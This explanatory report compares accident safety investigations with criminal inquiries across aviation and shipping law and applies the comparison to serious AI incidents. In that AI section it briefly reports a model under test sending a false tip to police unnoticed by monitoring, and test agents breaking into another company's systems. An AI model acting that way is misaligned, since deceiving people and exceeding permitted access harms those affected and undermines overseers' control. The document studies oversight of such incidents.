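# Safety investigation and criminal inquiry after serious AI incidents: who goes first

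## Why one accident gets two investigations

After a fatal transport accident, many countries investigate twice. A safety investigation aims only to find causes and prevent a recurrence, without assigning blame or liability. In a criminal inquiry, police, prosecutors or an examining judge (a judge who directs the gathering of evidence before trial) try to establish whether someone committed an offence. Both start from the same wreckage, recordings and few witnesses, so it matters who gets access to them first. Aviation, rail and shipping have had decades to write rules about this. Governments and developers now face the same problem with serious AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's behaviour, or its developer's loss of control over it, caused or nearly caused serious harm.

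France uses both kinds of investigation. BEA's *Safety investigation and judicial investigation* explains that when an accident is fatal and French authorities are involved, a prosecutor directs or supervises a judicial investigation while the BEA, the country's civil aviation safety investigator, carries out its own. The prosecutor's side looks for fault that could support a conviction, whereas the BEA does not presuppose that anyone committed an offence. In some other countries, the judicial investigation starts only after the safety investigation has ended.

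### What each investigation produces

A safety investigation ends in a published report. In aviation, the report sets out the facts, analyses them, states conclusions about causes and makes safety recommendations, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA). The causes can lie outside the cockpit, in a training syllabus or a maintenance schedule. The recommendations are not binding, as Desjardin (2020) points out in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*, so the report has to persuade the manufacturers, airlines and regulators who read it.

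A criminal inquiry ends in a decision on whether to charge and, if the case goes to trial, a verdict on a named person or company. In *When Worlds Collide*, Darby (2011) reviewed a book on such cases by Sofia Michaelides-Mateou and Andreas Mateou, who found that charges of breach of duty, negligence and manslaughter recur across very different legal systems. To convict, a prosecutor has to tie a particular defendant to a particular breach. A flaw in a fleet-wide maintenance schedule often doesn't help the prosecutor do that, and may even help the defence. One respondent to the two researchers' survey of pilots and air traffic controllers complained that the search for someone to prosecute focuses on pilots, controllers and mechanics and tends to ignore managerial and institutional causes.

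Criminal law also aims at prevention. In *Ethics & Good Practices in Accident Investigation & Judicial Proceedings*, the law professor Nadal Gómez counts deterrence as a secondary purpose that criminal law shares with safety investigation, but thinks criminal law's real deterrent effect is limited.

The standards of proof also differ. Criminal courts in English-speaking countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts require a probability above 50 per cent. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates air, rail and marine accidents, uses a standard between the two. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident, or another contributing factor, would "probably" not have occurred. The ATSB takes "probably" to mean more than 66 per cent, a figure the Australian Parliament printed in a report.

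That test is stricter than a civil court's for causes close to the accident, but it can be looser for causes further back. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes a "link-by-link" method, in which investigators judge each factor against the next factor in the chain. Inquiries into responsibility usually judge each factor against the accident itself. Suppose investigators are 70 per cent sure that a confusing manual led a mechanic to leave out a bolt, and 70 per cent sure that the missing bolt led to the crash. Each link passes the ATSB's test, but if the two judgements are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is too low even for a civil court. The manual still belongs in the safety report, with a recommendation to rewrite it, although nobody could convict its writer on that evidence. A court would therefore be wrong to treat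 a safety finding that something "contributed" as a finding of guilt.

Police can search premises, seize objects and arrest people, subject to suspects' rights, above all the right to stay silent. Safety investigators cannot arrest or charge anyone, but many can require witnesses to answer questions, with a penalty for refusing. An answer given under that threat is called a compelled statement, and much of the trouble over witnesses comes from what police may do with such statements.

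Criminal courts move far more slowly than safety investigations. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, the aviation rules recommend a preliminary report within thirty days. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible; otherwise, the investigating state must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. After an Airbus A320 crashed during a demonstration flight at Habsheim, France, in 1988, Darby reports, the criminal case took nine years to come to court and the appeal took another year. The criminal case over the July 2000 Concorde crash near Paris did not come to trial until 2010.

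A long trial can harm safety if the safety report has to wait for it, because other aircraft of the same type keep flying with any defect the report would have described. The law firm DAC Beachcroft names parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common cause of delay in publishing final accident reports. Some states give the criminal case priority, and suspend the safety investigation, restrict its access to evidence or hold back its report until the case is over.

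### Annex 13 and the separation rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body with 193 member states, sets the international rules for investigating aviation accidents. The rules are in Annex 13 to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, and the ICAO Council first adopted them in 1951. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) states that the sole objective of an investigation is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", not apportioning blame or liability.

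Desjardin quotes two further provisions that protect that objective. Each state must set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. Any investigation under the annex must also be separate from judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability. Desjardin says independence makes the findings credible and keeps records available, since people and companies may stop supplying them if they expect disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

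The separation rule keeps the two proceedings distinct, but they can still run at the same time on the same material. The annex has only a recommendation on how to share that material, which is that states should ensure cooperation between safety investigators and judicial authorities so that judicial proceedings do not impede the safety investigation. A note lists what this cooperation might cover, including access to the site, preserving evidence and resolving conflicts. In ICAO's audits, worldwide implementation of the cooperation and separation provisions together was only about 42 per cent by October 2020.

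Part of the explanation is that Article 26 of the Chicago Convention obliges a state to hold an inquiry by ICAO's procedure only as far as its own laws permit. The foreword to ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010) repeats this limit. ICAO has no authority over national courts or prosecutors, as Darby notes. According to ICAO, some states had terminated safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and final reports had come late or never. In March 2026 its Council tried to address this with an amendment, applicable from 23 November 2028, which makes clear that safety investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. That does not by itself give them first access, the right to reach evidence or a witness before the other investigation does.

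States coordinate the two investigations in two ways, often in combination. Some give one investigation "investigative priority", which means that by law it leads and the others must not impede it. Many also make advance arrangements, which are written agreements on how safety investigators and judicial authorities will share evidence after an accident. The BEA has signed or amended such agreements with the French ministries of justice and the interior since 2014, to meet a requirement of European law.

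### Where the two investigations collide

Michaelides-Mateou and Mateou collected 27 aviation accidents that led to criminal investigations between 1956 and 1999, and 28 between 2000 and 2009. Recent cases are easier to find than old ones, and air traffic grew greatly over the period, so the increase overstates how much more willing prosecutors became. The cases are few, but they include many of the accidents the industry most needed to learn from. In these cases, safety investigators and prosecutors tend to meet at four points.

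- The site and the physical evidence: a safety engineer may need to cut open a cracked part to see how the crack grew, and the cut destroys an exhibit that a defence expert would have wanted intact.
- Recorded data: French judicial authorities put the flight recorders under seal and then hand them to the BEA, because only one set of people can hold the original at a time.
- Witnesses: a pilot who tells a safety investigator frankly about missing a checklist item has also described what may be an offence, and a pilot who has already talked to a defence lawyer may say nothing to either side.
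- The finished analysis: in one of the criminal cases in Darby's review, the court accepted the safety report's finding of probable cause and admitted the whole report as evidence.

Annex 13 deals with some of this by restricting what safety investigators may hand over. A state may not normally release protected safety records, which include witness statements, cockpit recordings, the investigators' analyses and the draft final report, for any purpose except accident investigation. However, an authority that the state designates, which in a criminal case may be a court, can apply the balancing test and order disclosure if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Desjardin says that the protection does not aim to prevent the administration of justice. The published final report is not protected, so a prosecutor can read it and work backwards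 from its findings.

### Incident reporting, just culture and the chilling effect

Aviation accidents are too rare for people to learn quickly from them alone, so most safety information comes from reports of smaller events, such as an aircraft at the wrong altitude, a tool left in an engine, or two aircraft too close together. The law requires people or companies to report certain types of event. Voluntary reporting covers the rest, including hazards and mistakes that nobody else noticed, and it depends wholly on goodwill. If a controller misreads a strip of paper and nothing happens, nobody else will know unless the controller reports it.

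Under Annex 19, ICAO's annex on safety management, states must protect data from voluntary reporting systems against use in disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings, unless an exception applies. ICAO only recommends the same protection for data from mandatory systems. Once a state opens an accident investigation, the Annex 13 rules apply instead to the records that Annex 13 lists.

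These protections rest on the idea of a just culture, in which honest errors are not punished but gross negligence and deliberate violations are. In Desjardin's account, staff can trust that nobody will punish them for acts or omissions "commensurate with their training and experience". This protects a mechanic who misreads an ambiguous drawing, but not one who signs for an inspection that never took place. The cases in between are harder, and they are usually decided by a prosecutor or judge with little experience of the work.

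Safety investigators fear that people will stop talking if prosecutors draw the line in the wrong place, or seem likely to. This fall in reporting or candour caused by fear of punishment is called the chilling effect. A report helps strangers and can hurt only the person who files it, so even a small risk of prosecution may be enough to deter someone from filing. In the survey by Michaelides-Mateou and Mateou, most pilots and controllers thought prosecutions had either no effect or a bad effect on safety, and one wrote that prosecuting people "discourages others from reporting their mistakes". A very small number disagreed, including one who wanted gross negligence prosecuted to show that it is not tolerated in aviation. The respondents could themselves face prosecution, and an opinion survey cannot show whether anyone actually filed fewer reports.

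### The same problem with AI

After an AI incident, the developer's computer logs provide the kind of evidence that wreckage and the flight recorder provide after a plane crash, and its engineers are the witnesses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model under test at the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. A safety investigator would want to know why monitoring missed the tip for two months, while a prosecutor would ask whether anyone at the company knew sooner. Both would have to rely on the same logs and the same few engineers.

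A serious AI incident could plausibly lead to a criminal inquiry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) observed that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Because nobody can put a model on trial, a criminal inquiry would have to look for a guilty person or company, and so would examine what staff knew about the risk and what they did about it. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which describes what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be as valuable to a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

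OpenAI has already drawn both kinds of interest. Three outside researchers spent six days on its premises working out what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. By mid-November the state had sued, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). A lawsuit gives engineers much the same reason as a prosecution to be careful about what they write down.

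Unlike in aviation, no American body has a mandate to conduct safety investigations of AI incidents in general. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a crash that involves an automated car, because it is a transport accident. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that if the companies had kept quiet about that summer's hacking failures, no independent institution would have discovered them or confirmed what happened. Federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes, but it is voluntary and leaves the analysis to the developer. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would create a cyber and AI review board. For now, safety investigation falls to the developer's own staff and any outsiders the developer lets in, and neither can offer witnesses protection comparable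 to that of Annex 13.

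## Which investigation has priority

When police and safety investigators both want to examine the same wreck, a law passed beforehand can settle who leads. In the United States, safety investigators lead after most kinds of transport accident, but must hand the lead to the FBI if the cause looks like an intentional crime. European Union law gives neither side the lead after aviation accidents and has the two investigations run in parallel. Elsewhere, the criminal investigation may take priority, or the law may not specify who leads. The rules differ in who decides that a crime is likely, how much evidence that decision requires, when it is made, and what the investigators who aren't leading may still do.

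### The American rule

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and cannot regulate or punish anyone. Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives its investigations priority over those of any other federal body after aircraft, railway and pipeline accidents, and after road accidents that it chooses to investigate. Other agencies may take part in an investigation but not in deciding the probable cause. An NTSB regulation also gives it the first right of access to wreckage.

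Despite this priority, other federal agencies keep their own authority to investigate and may get information directly from companies and witnesses, so FBI agents can interview a mechanic in the same week as the NTSB. The NTSB and the other agencies must promptly exchange relevant information. The priority binds only federal bodies, not state prosecutors or local police. For road accidents, Congress changed the wording in 2024 so that the NTSB and the state investigate concurrently, and both must get timely access to what they need, including for the state's criminal work.

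If a federal law enforcement agency notifies the NTSB that it suspects an intentional criminal act caused the accident, the NTSB keeps the lead but must consult the agency and make sure that evidence of the crime is preserved. The NTSB must give up its priority to the FBI only if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that such an act may have caused the accident. Even then, the NTSB may continue its own investigation.

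The chair cannot veto the Attorney General's decision, and the section sets no deadline for it and provides no appeal. The standard is also low, since the circumstances need only point to a possible crime. The section has no procedure for returning priority to the NTSB if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, as it did in the case that led Congress to write the rule.

### TWA 800 and the 2000 amendment

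On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people on board. Most of the wreckage lay about 100 feet down on the sea floor. Many witnesses had seen a streak of light, and terrorism was a reasonable fear three years after the first World Trade Center bombing and one year after the Oklahoma City bombing.

When TWA Flight 800 crashed, the NTSB already had priority by statute and a 1977 agreement with the FBI on accident investigations. The FBI ran the investigation anyway. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), said the bureau had "commandeered" it.

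Michael Marx, who headed the NTSB's materials laboratory at the time, told the hearing that a bomb or missile had been a real possibility in the first weeks. By the autumn most of the wreckage was in a hangar, and it showed no bomb or missile damage. Marx thought it was unreasonable for the FBI to keep pushing the theory after that.

The FBI also controlled how the NTSB's engineers worked. At first it allowed only its own photographer to take pictures in the hangar, and it insisted on developing all the film. One set of photographs never reached Marx. Frank Zakar, another NTSB metallurgist, handed in film of the hangar's layout and never got it back, so he could not brief headquarters on the operation.

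The FBI's leading role did not even ensure that evidence would be usable in court. Henry Hughes, an NTSB investigator and former police officer, testified that victims' clothing went mouldy and lost its value as evidence when a refrigerated truck ran out of fuel. He also saw an FBI agent trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer.

Grassley's most serious charge was that the FBI withheld from the NTSB a January 1997 report in which the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) attributed the crash to mechanical failure. He said the FBI did so because defence lawyers could have used the report if the case had gone to trial. The FBI produced an unsigned draft letter from March 1997 that was meant to accompany a copy, but the NTSB's mail log had no record of it arriving.

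It is harder to show that the conflict delayed a safety measure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*, the NTSB had called for design changes to the aircraft in mid-December 1996, before the ATF wrote its report. Lewis Schiliro, who headed the FBI's New York office, defended the investigation as one of the bureau's most thorough, but said the bureau had changed its policies to improve cooperation. About ten months after the ATF report, by Grassley's count, the FBI agreed that there had been no crime. In August 2000 the NTSB attributed the accident to an explosion in the centre wing fuel tank and found that the streak of light was burning fuel from the aircraft.

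The NTSB had meanwhile asked Congress to confirm its priority over every accident in its jurisdiction, including those caused deliberately. It argued that without a clear rule, any compromise with criminal investigators could depend on the "circumstances and personalities involved", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999). Congress's amendment, which became law on 1 November 2000, confirmed the NTSB's lead but added the exception for intentional crimes, in wording negotiated with both agencies. The committee justified the exception by citing the FBI's statutory jurisdiction over crimes involving aircraft and the need to preserve evidence for a prosecution from the start.

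The amendment might not have changed much in July 1996. A 747 had exploded without warning and witnesses described something like a missile, so the Attorney General could probably have made the determination within days, and the FBI would then have lawfully led the investigation. But a named official would have had to consult the NTSB and then make the decision, instead of the larger agency taking over. The NTSB would also have had an express right to keep working. From the autumn onwards, when the wreckage no longer supported the missile theory, the amended law would have given the NTSB no procedure for regaining the lead.

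### Ships and the Baltimore bridge

Major marine casualties are not on the list of accidents over which the NTSB has priority. The Coast Guard also investigates them, and in 1999 it normally took precedence. The NTSB asked Congress to change this, but the House committee did not think the change was needed "at this time".

Some members of Congress were uneasy because the Coast Guard also regulates ships and can end up investigating its own work. In May 1999 an amphibious passenger vessel sank in Arkansas, killing 13 people. Representative James Oberstar told the House that the Coast Guard had inspected the vessel and ordered its owner to fit bilge alarms, but had not made sure the owner complied (*National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999*, Congressional Record, 1999). The Coast Guard then led the investigation into the sinking. Congress settled for requiring the two agencies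 to revise their memorandum on which of them leads an investigation.

The exception therefore comes from a division of work between two agencies that both look for causes, but it also affects criminal inquiries. After a major shipping accident, the NTSB has no statutory priority over the FBI, so criminal investigators can start work without waiting for a decision from the Attorney General.

Criminal and safety investigators both worked on the Baltimore bridge collapse. On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power twice within four minutes while leaving port and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, an Environmental Protection Agency official said that the agency's criminal investigators were among the first people aboard the wrecked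 ship. The FBI and the Coast Guard's criminal investigators also worked on the case, while the NTSB carried out a safety investigation.

*Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the NTSB concluded an improperly secured signal wire set off the first blackout. Prosecutors also think a loose wire was the likely cause, but their case is mainly about the second blackout. They allege that the ship's operators used a flushing pump to supply fuel to two of its four generators. The pump could not restart by itself after a power cut, so the generators lost their fuel supply and the ship lost power again. The indictment alleges that with the proper pumps, the Dali would have recovered power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

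The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026) reported that a grand jury returned the indictment on 8 April 2026, with 18 charges against two companies in the Synergy group and a shore-based superintendent, Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair. The announced charges include wilful failure to tell the Coast Guard about a known hazard, and obstruction and false statements in the NTSB's own investigation. Prosecutors say, for example, that Nair falsely told the NTSB he was unaware that the flushing pump was feeding the generators. None of the announced charges alleges an intention to hit the bridge.

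In June 2026 the ship's chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, admitted knowing about the unsafe fuel arrangement and not reporting it. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors will not pursue the case as long as Deenadayalan keeps to its terms. The companies and Nair deny wrongdoing. The companies pleaded not guilty to a superseding indictment on 31 July, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). A separate WCBM report says the judge has set the trial for October 2027.

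The NTSB reached its conclusions well before that trial date, so the parallel criminal inquiry did not delay the safety findings until a verdict. The case does not show whether the crew and the company would have told the NTSB more if criminal investigators had stayed away at first. The false-statement charges suggest that someone may have misled investigators in at least one important interview, though a court has yet to decide whether anyone lied.

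### Parallel investigations in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) adopts the separation rule of Annex 13. The investigator-in-charge is entitled to immediate, unrestricted access to the site and the wreckage even when a judicial investigation is under way. Judicial authorities keep their powers under national law, which may include seizing evidence. When the investigator and the judicial authorities want the same object, custody rules apply, as do the advance arrangements that every member state must make, such as the French agreements.

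Under Article 12(2), if safety investigators know or suspect that an act of unlawful interference was involved, the investigator-in-charge must immediately inform the competent authorities. "Unlawful interference" is aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, though the regulation leaves its definition to national law. The investigators must also share relevant information with those authorities at once, within the limits that protect witness statements and other sensitive records. The authorities may take control of the site, but they do not take over the safety investigation, which continues in coordination with them.

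In Europe, suspicion is enough to trigger the alert, whereas the American handover needs a formal determination by the Attorney General. Europe can use a lower threshold because a mistaken alert does less harm than a mistaken handover, since the safety investigators pass on information but do not lose a lead role. In France, where a prosecutor is already investigating after a fatal accident, the alert may only change what the prosecutor looks for.

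Germanwings Flight 9525 strained this arrangement almost immediately. The Airbus A320 crashed in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. Searchers found the cockpit voice recorder the same day, and the BEA extracted the audio. On 26 March the Marseille prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground.

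In the United States, evidence like that would very probably have led the Attorney General to transfer the lead to the FBI. In France, the BEA continued its investigation and published its final report a year later. The report confirmed that the co-pilot had acted deliberately and examined how a pilot with a serious mental illness had still been flying. Its recommendations dealt with medical confidentiality and with pilots' fear of losing their income if they reported an illness. A prosecutor looking for someone to charge might have had little reason to pursue those issues, especially as the person most responsible was dead.

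The BEA did lose control over publication under the parallel system. The public learned the central finding from a prosecutor two days after the crash, long before the BEA had finished its analysis. The announcement was correct, but if the prosecutor had misread the recording, the safety investigators would have had to correct a story that had already been reported around the world.

### Police raids and the absence of a clear leader

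In countries that give the criminal case priority, whoever leads it largely decides when the safety investigators can work. Negligence can be enough to open a criminal case, so one may begin after almost any fatal accident.

South Korea's response to the Jeju Air disaster may at first look like a case of the criminal inquiry taking priority. On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737 landed at Muan airport without its landing gear extended, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. On 2 January 2025, when safety investigators had barely begun their work, police searched the airport, the airline's Seoul office and a regional aviation office for evidence of professional negligence.

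But a raid does not prove that a country lacks a priority rule. American law gave the NTSB priority in investigating the 1996 crash of a ValuJet airliner in Florida, but the FBI could still search the premises of SabreTech, an aircraft repair company. SabreTech's lawyer, Kenneth Quinn, complained that 50 agents had raided the company, in testimony published in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000).

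The better test of priority is whether the police can stop safety investigators from seeing, copying or testing evidence they need. The searches in South Korea after the Jeju Air crash show that the criminal inquiry started early and treated negligence as a possible crime, but they don't show that the safety investigators lost access to anything. The case is therefore weak evidence about which investigation had priority.

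### Why the American trigger needs intent

The American rule gives criminal investigators the lead only for intentional acts, so the NTSB keeps it in many other cases. The NTSB leads when a mechanic carelessly leaves out a bolt, even though that may be a crime in some states, and when an airline has been grossly negligent, for example by ignoring repeated warnings about the same defect.

Evidence of negligence usually comes too late to help decide which investigation should lead in the first days. At the 2000 hearing, Daniel Campbell, then the NTSB's managing director, cited a senior environmental crimes prosecutor who had said that the Justice Department typically looks for deliberate acts that involve a history of violations, decisions by senior managers, a wide risk to the public or a company that obstructs investigators. Campbell said that these signs rarely appear until an investigation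 is well advanced. The safety investigation often uncovers them, so letting it go first also gives prosecutors a better basis for deciding whether to act.

A trigger that included negligence would also be hard to limit to serious cases. Paul McCarthy of the Air Line Pilots Association told the same hearing that nearly 75 per cent of American aircraft accidents involve human error. Gross negligence is much rarer, but investigators often cannot tell it from ordinary error on the first day. If suspicion of negligence were enough, the FBI might lead the investigation of a large share of crashes and find an ordinary mistake in most of them.

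The deliberate destruction of an aircraft is different because whoever planted one bomb may plant another. Police need to find that person quickly, and they have the informants, search powers and forensic laboratories to do it. An engineer's report on how the fuselage broke up is still useful, but not for finding the bomber.

The line is least convincing when a company hides what it did. NTSB investigators work in groups that include people from the manufacturer and the airline, because they know the equipment. A company that has falsified its maintenance records may therefore have staff in the investigation who can see what the NTSB has found and what it still lacks. Police with a search warrant could seize the records before anyone altered them. The NTSB's main protection is that lying to it is a crime, as the Dali charges illustrate, but a prosecution for lying comes after the lie has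 already damaged the investigation.

Concealment may trigger the handover, depending on how one reads "intentional criminal act". Someone who signs for an inspection that never happened has intentionally committed a crime, and the missing inspection may have caused the crash, even though the signer wanted the aircraft to land safely. Read literally, the statute would let the Attorney General hand such a case to the FBI.

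The House committee seems to have meant something narrower, since it wrote about sabotage and "intentional destruction". Campbell, however, listed obstruction and corporate non-compliance among the signs of a prosecutable case, and then said that the NTSB must notify the authorities when it finds evidence of intentional criminal behaviour. The statute does not define the phrase. If the Dali had been an aircraft, the Attorney General could reasonably have decided either way on whether the alleged decision to run it with an unsafe pump counted as intentional criminal behaviour.

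The narrower reading fits the purpose of the rule better. When records have been falsified, evidence needs to be preserved quickly, and the NTSB can arrange that with the police while still leading the investigation. It would help if Congress confirmed this reading, because the statute's duty to preserve evidence depends on the same undefined phrase.

### Switching too early or too late

An early handover can make witnesses unwilling to talk to safety investigators. Marshall Filler, a lawyer for aircraft repair stations, told the 2000 hearing about two fatal accidents, one involving cargo loading and the other maintenance. In each, six to eight workers told the NTSB what they had done, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned the industry almost at once. Filler thought the warnings would have come later, if at all, had the workers refused to talk. He represented companies that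 wanted protection from prosecution, but investigators clearly learn more when the people who did the work talk to them.

Witnesses did refuse to be interviewed after a pipeline explosion killed three people in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999. A criminal investigation began immediately, and more than a year later, Campbell said, the NTSB still had not been able to interview most of the key people who had been operating the pipeline. The NTSB had priority throughout, so the start of a criminal inquiry may be enough to silence witnesses even when safety investigators formally lead.

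False alarms are likely because sabotage is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 unexplained crashes are deliberate, and that the first signs look suspicious in 90 per cent of the deliberate crashes and 20 per cent of the accidents. On average, 4.5 deliberate crashes and 19 accidents will look suspicious, so only about one suspicious case in five is a crime (4.5 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 0.19). It may still be right to let the FBI lead in every suspicious case for a few weeks, given the danger of another attack. But the lead should then return to the safety investigators in most cases, and American law has no procedure for that. Requiring the Attorney General to review the decision after, say, sixty days would have suited TWA 800 well.

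A late handover puts the prosecution at risk. Campbell acknowledged that evidence of a crime could be damaged or lost during a safety investigation, and said that the NTSB adapts its procedures when another agency asks it to. This helps only if the other agency already suspects a crime. If nobody does, engineers may take apart a component that a court will later want to see intact, and a suspect has time to destroy documents or leave the country.

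People close to the same cases disagreed about how well the American order of priority had worked. Guy Lewis, the federal prosecutor in Miami, told the House hearing in July 2000 that the government had moved in after the NTSB finished, in both the ValuJet case and the crash of a Fine Air cargo aircraft. A month later the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) listed both crashes among the NTSB investigations affected by criminal inquiries. The committee said such inquiries had delayed findings of probable cause and safety recommendations, and that in some cases court orders had stopped the NTSB from testing critical components.

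Lewis was defending a prosecutor's office. The committee, which was arguing for a bill the NTSB wanted, did not say what had gone wrong in each investigation. The two accounts may also describe different prosecutors. Quinn said that a Florida state prosecutor had announced a 220-count murder and manslaughter indictment against SabreTech on the same day as the federal charges. The NTSB's priority would not have restrained that prosecutor at any stage, and the 2000 amendment did not change this.

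| | Who decides | On what evidence | When | What the side without the lead keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States: aircraft, railways, pipelines** | The NTSB leads unless the Attorney General, after consulting its chair, transfers the lead to the FBI | Circumstances reasonably indicate a possible intentional criminal act | At any time; no deadline and no procedure for handing the lead back | The NTSB may continue its investigation; before a transfer, other federal agencies may also investigate |
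| **United States: major shipping accidents** | The Coast Guard and the NTSB settle the safety lead between them; neither has statutory priority over the FBI under section 1131 | No special threshold for criminal investigators to start | From the first day | Each agency keeps its own powers |
| **European Union: aviation** | Nobody transfers a lead; the investigator-in-charge alerts the authorities | Knowledge or suspicion of unlawful interference | Immediately | Safety investigators keep their access and may continue; judicial authorities keep their national powers |
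| **Countries that put the criminal case first** | The prosecutor or judge | A suspected offence, which may include negligence | When the criminal case opens | The safety investigation may have to stop, accept restricted access or delay its report |

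## Who holds the wreckage, the recorders and the data

A safety investigator who legally leads the investigation can still be unable to work if a judge has the broken part locked in a hangar. Custody rules determine who keeps an object and who must ask permission to open or test it.

### From the crash site to the laboratory

Airliners carry two flight recorders, one for cockpit sound and one for data such as speed, altitude and engine power. Suppose searchers find one in a field on the evening of a fatal crash.

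If safety investigators have custody, the investigator-in-charge signs for the recorder and takes it to a laboratory, where technicians copy its memory. A police officer may accompany the recorder on the way. The judge can ask for a copy, but the original stays with the safety investigators, who can re-examine it when new questions come up.

If a judge seizes the recorder, police seal it as an exhibit, and the judge decides which laboratory reads it and who attends. The safety investigators may have a right of access, but they have to use it through the judge's office. That may delay a single read-out by only a day or two. It causes more trouble with wreckage, because investigators often change their minds about which parts matter and want to examine the same piece several times.

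Under Article 12(1) of Regulation 996/2010, the European Union's law on aviation accidents, the safety investigator-in-charge keeps custody of the recorders and any physical evidence when a judicial investigation opens. The investigator must also ensure traceability by keeping an unbroken record of where each item has been and what anyone has done to it. The judicial authority may appoint an official to accompany an item to the place of read-out or testing. An official who has watched the whole process can later tell a court that nobody swapped or altered the recorder, so the prosecution loses little by not holding it.

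The paragraph also requires that, in countries where a judge may seize evidence, the investigator-in-charge must have "immediate and unlimited access to and use of such evidence". The rules therefore let investigators do the same work under either system, but in practice whoever holds a piece of evidence can make the other side wait for it.

Article 11 also lets the investigator-in-charge order an immediate listing of evidence, control the removal of debris, take control of the recorders and see the results of autopsies and medical tests. Airlines, manufacturers, maintenance companies and regulators must give the investigator access to their records. The investigator must extend these rights to the representatives of other countries taking part, and to their advisers, to the extent needed for them to participate effectively.

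Under Article 13, nobody may take samples or move wreckage before safety investigators arrive, except for safety reasons, to help the injured, or with the express permission of the authorities in control of the site, who should consult the safety investigators when possible. The state must photograph or otherwise record anything that might disappear. Airlines and others involved must preserve their own recordings, and in particular stop a recorder from erasing the crew's conversation after the flight. Cockpit voice recorders record over their oldest material, so one that keeps running after an emergency landing can erase the recording of the emergency.

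### Copies and destructive tests

Much of the evidence after a plane crash is data, such as recorder memory, radar tracks, radio calls, video and maintenance files. Once someone has made a good copy, safety and criminal investigators can study it at the same time, as they could with an AI system's logs and model weights. The main risk is that nobody makes the copy in time. Investigators may also disagree about who handles the original or who may listen to the cockpit audio.

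If a recorder is badly damaged, technicians may have to cut open the casing or repair a circuit board before they can read the memory. A mistake could destroy the data, so the judge has good reason to want an official in the room.

Testing physical evidence can use it up or change it. A few millilitres of fluid from a pump may be enough for only one chemical analysis, and taking apart a jammed valve may free whatever jammed it. The defence may attack a result that its own expert cannot repeat, but delaying the test leaves other aircraft flying with the same valve. Making a copy solves neither problem, so these tests cause the hardest disputes.

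Under Article 12(1), the investigator-in-charge needs the judicial authorities' prior agreement to any examination that may alter or destroy physical evidence. If they have not agreed within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed two weeks from the request, the investigator may go ahead. For example, if the investigator asks on 1 March to dismantle the valve, the judge has until 15 March at the latest to send an expert, ask for photographs or propose a joint test.

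The limit is open to challenge. The requirement for agreement applies "without prejudice to national law", and under the regulation's preamble, states should meet the needs of safety investigators "without compromising the objectives of a judicial investigation". A judge could rely on either phrase to argue that a refusal still counts after two weeks. A judge could also keep the valve in a storeroom after the deadline. That would breach the duty to give immediate access, but somebody would have to enforce the duty.

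### The French arrangement

France has settled many of the practical details in the BEA's *Advance Arrangement Relating to Air Safety Investigations*, an agreement the bureau signed with the Ministry of Justice in September 2014. Anything of interest to the judicial investigation goes under judicial seal and stays under seal even while the BEA has it, so an object's legal status does not depend on its location.

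BEA investigators may move around the accident site without taking orders from the judicial authority, and the two teams normally make their observations in parallel. The judicial team may begin before the BEA arrives, but it must notify the BEA's duty staff and ask for their advice, unless it cannot reach them. If one team is absent, it receives a full copy of the other's observations.

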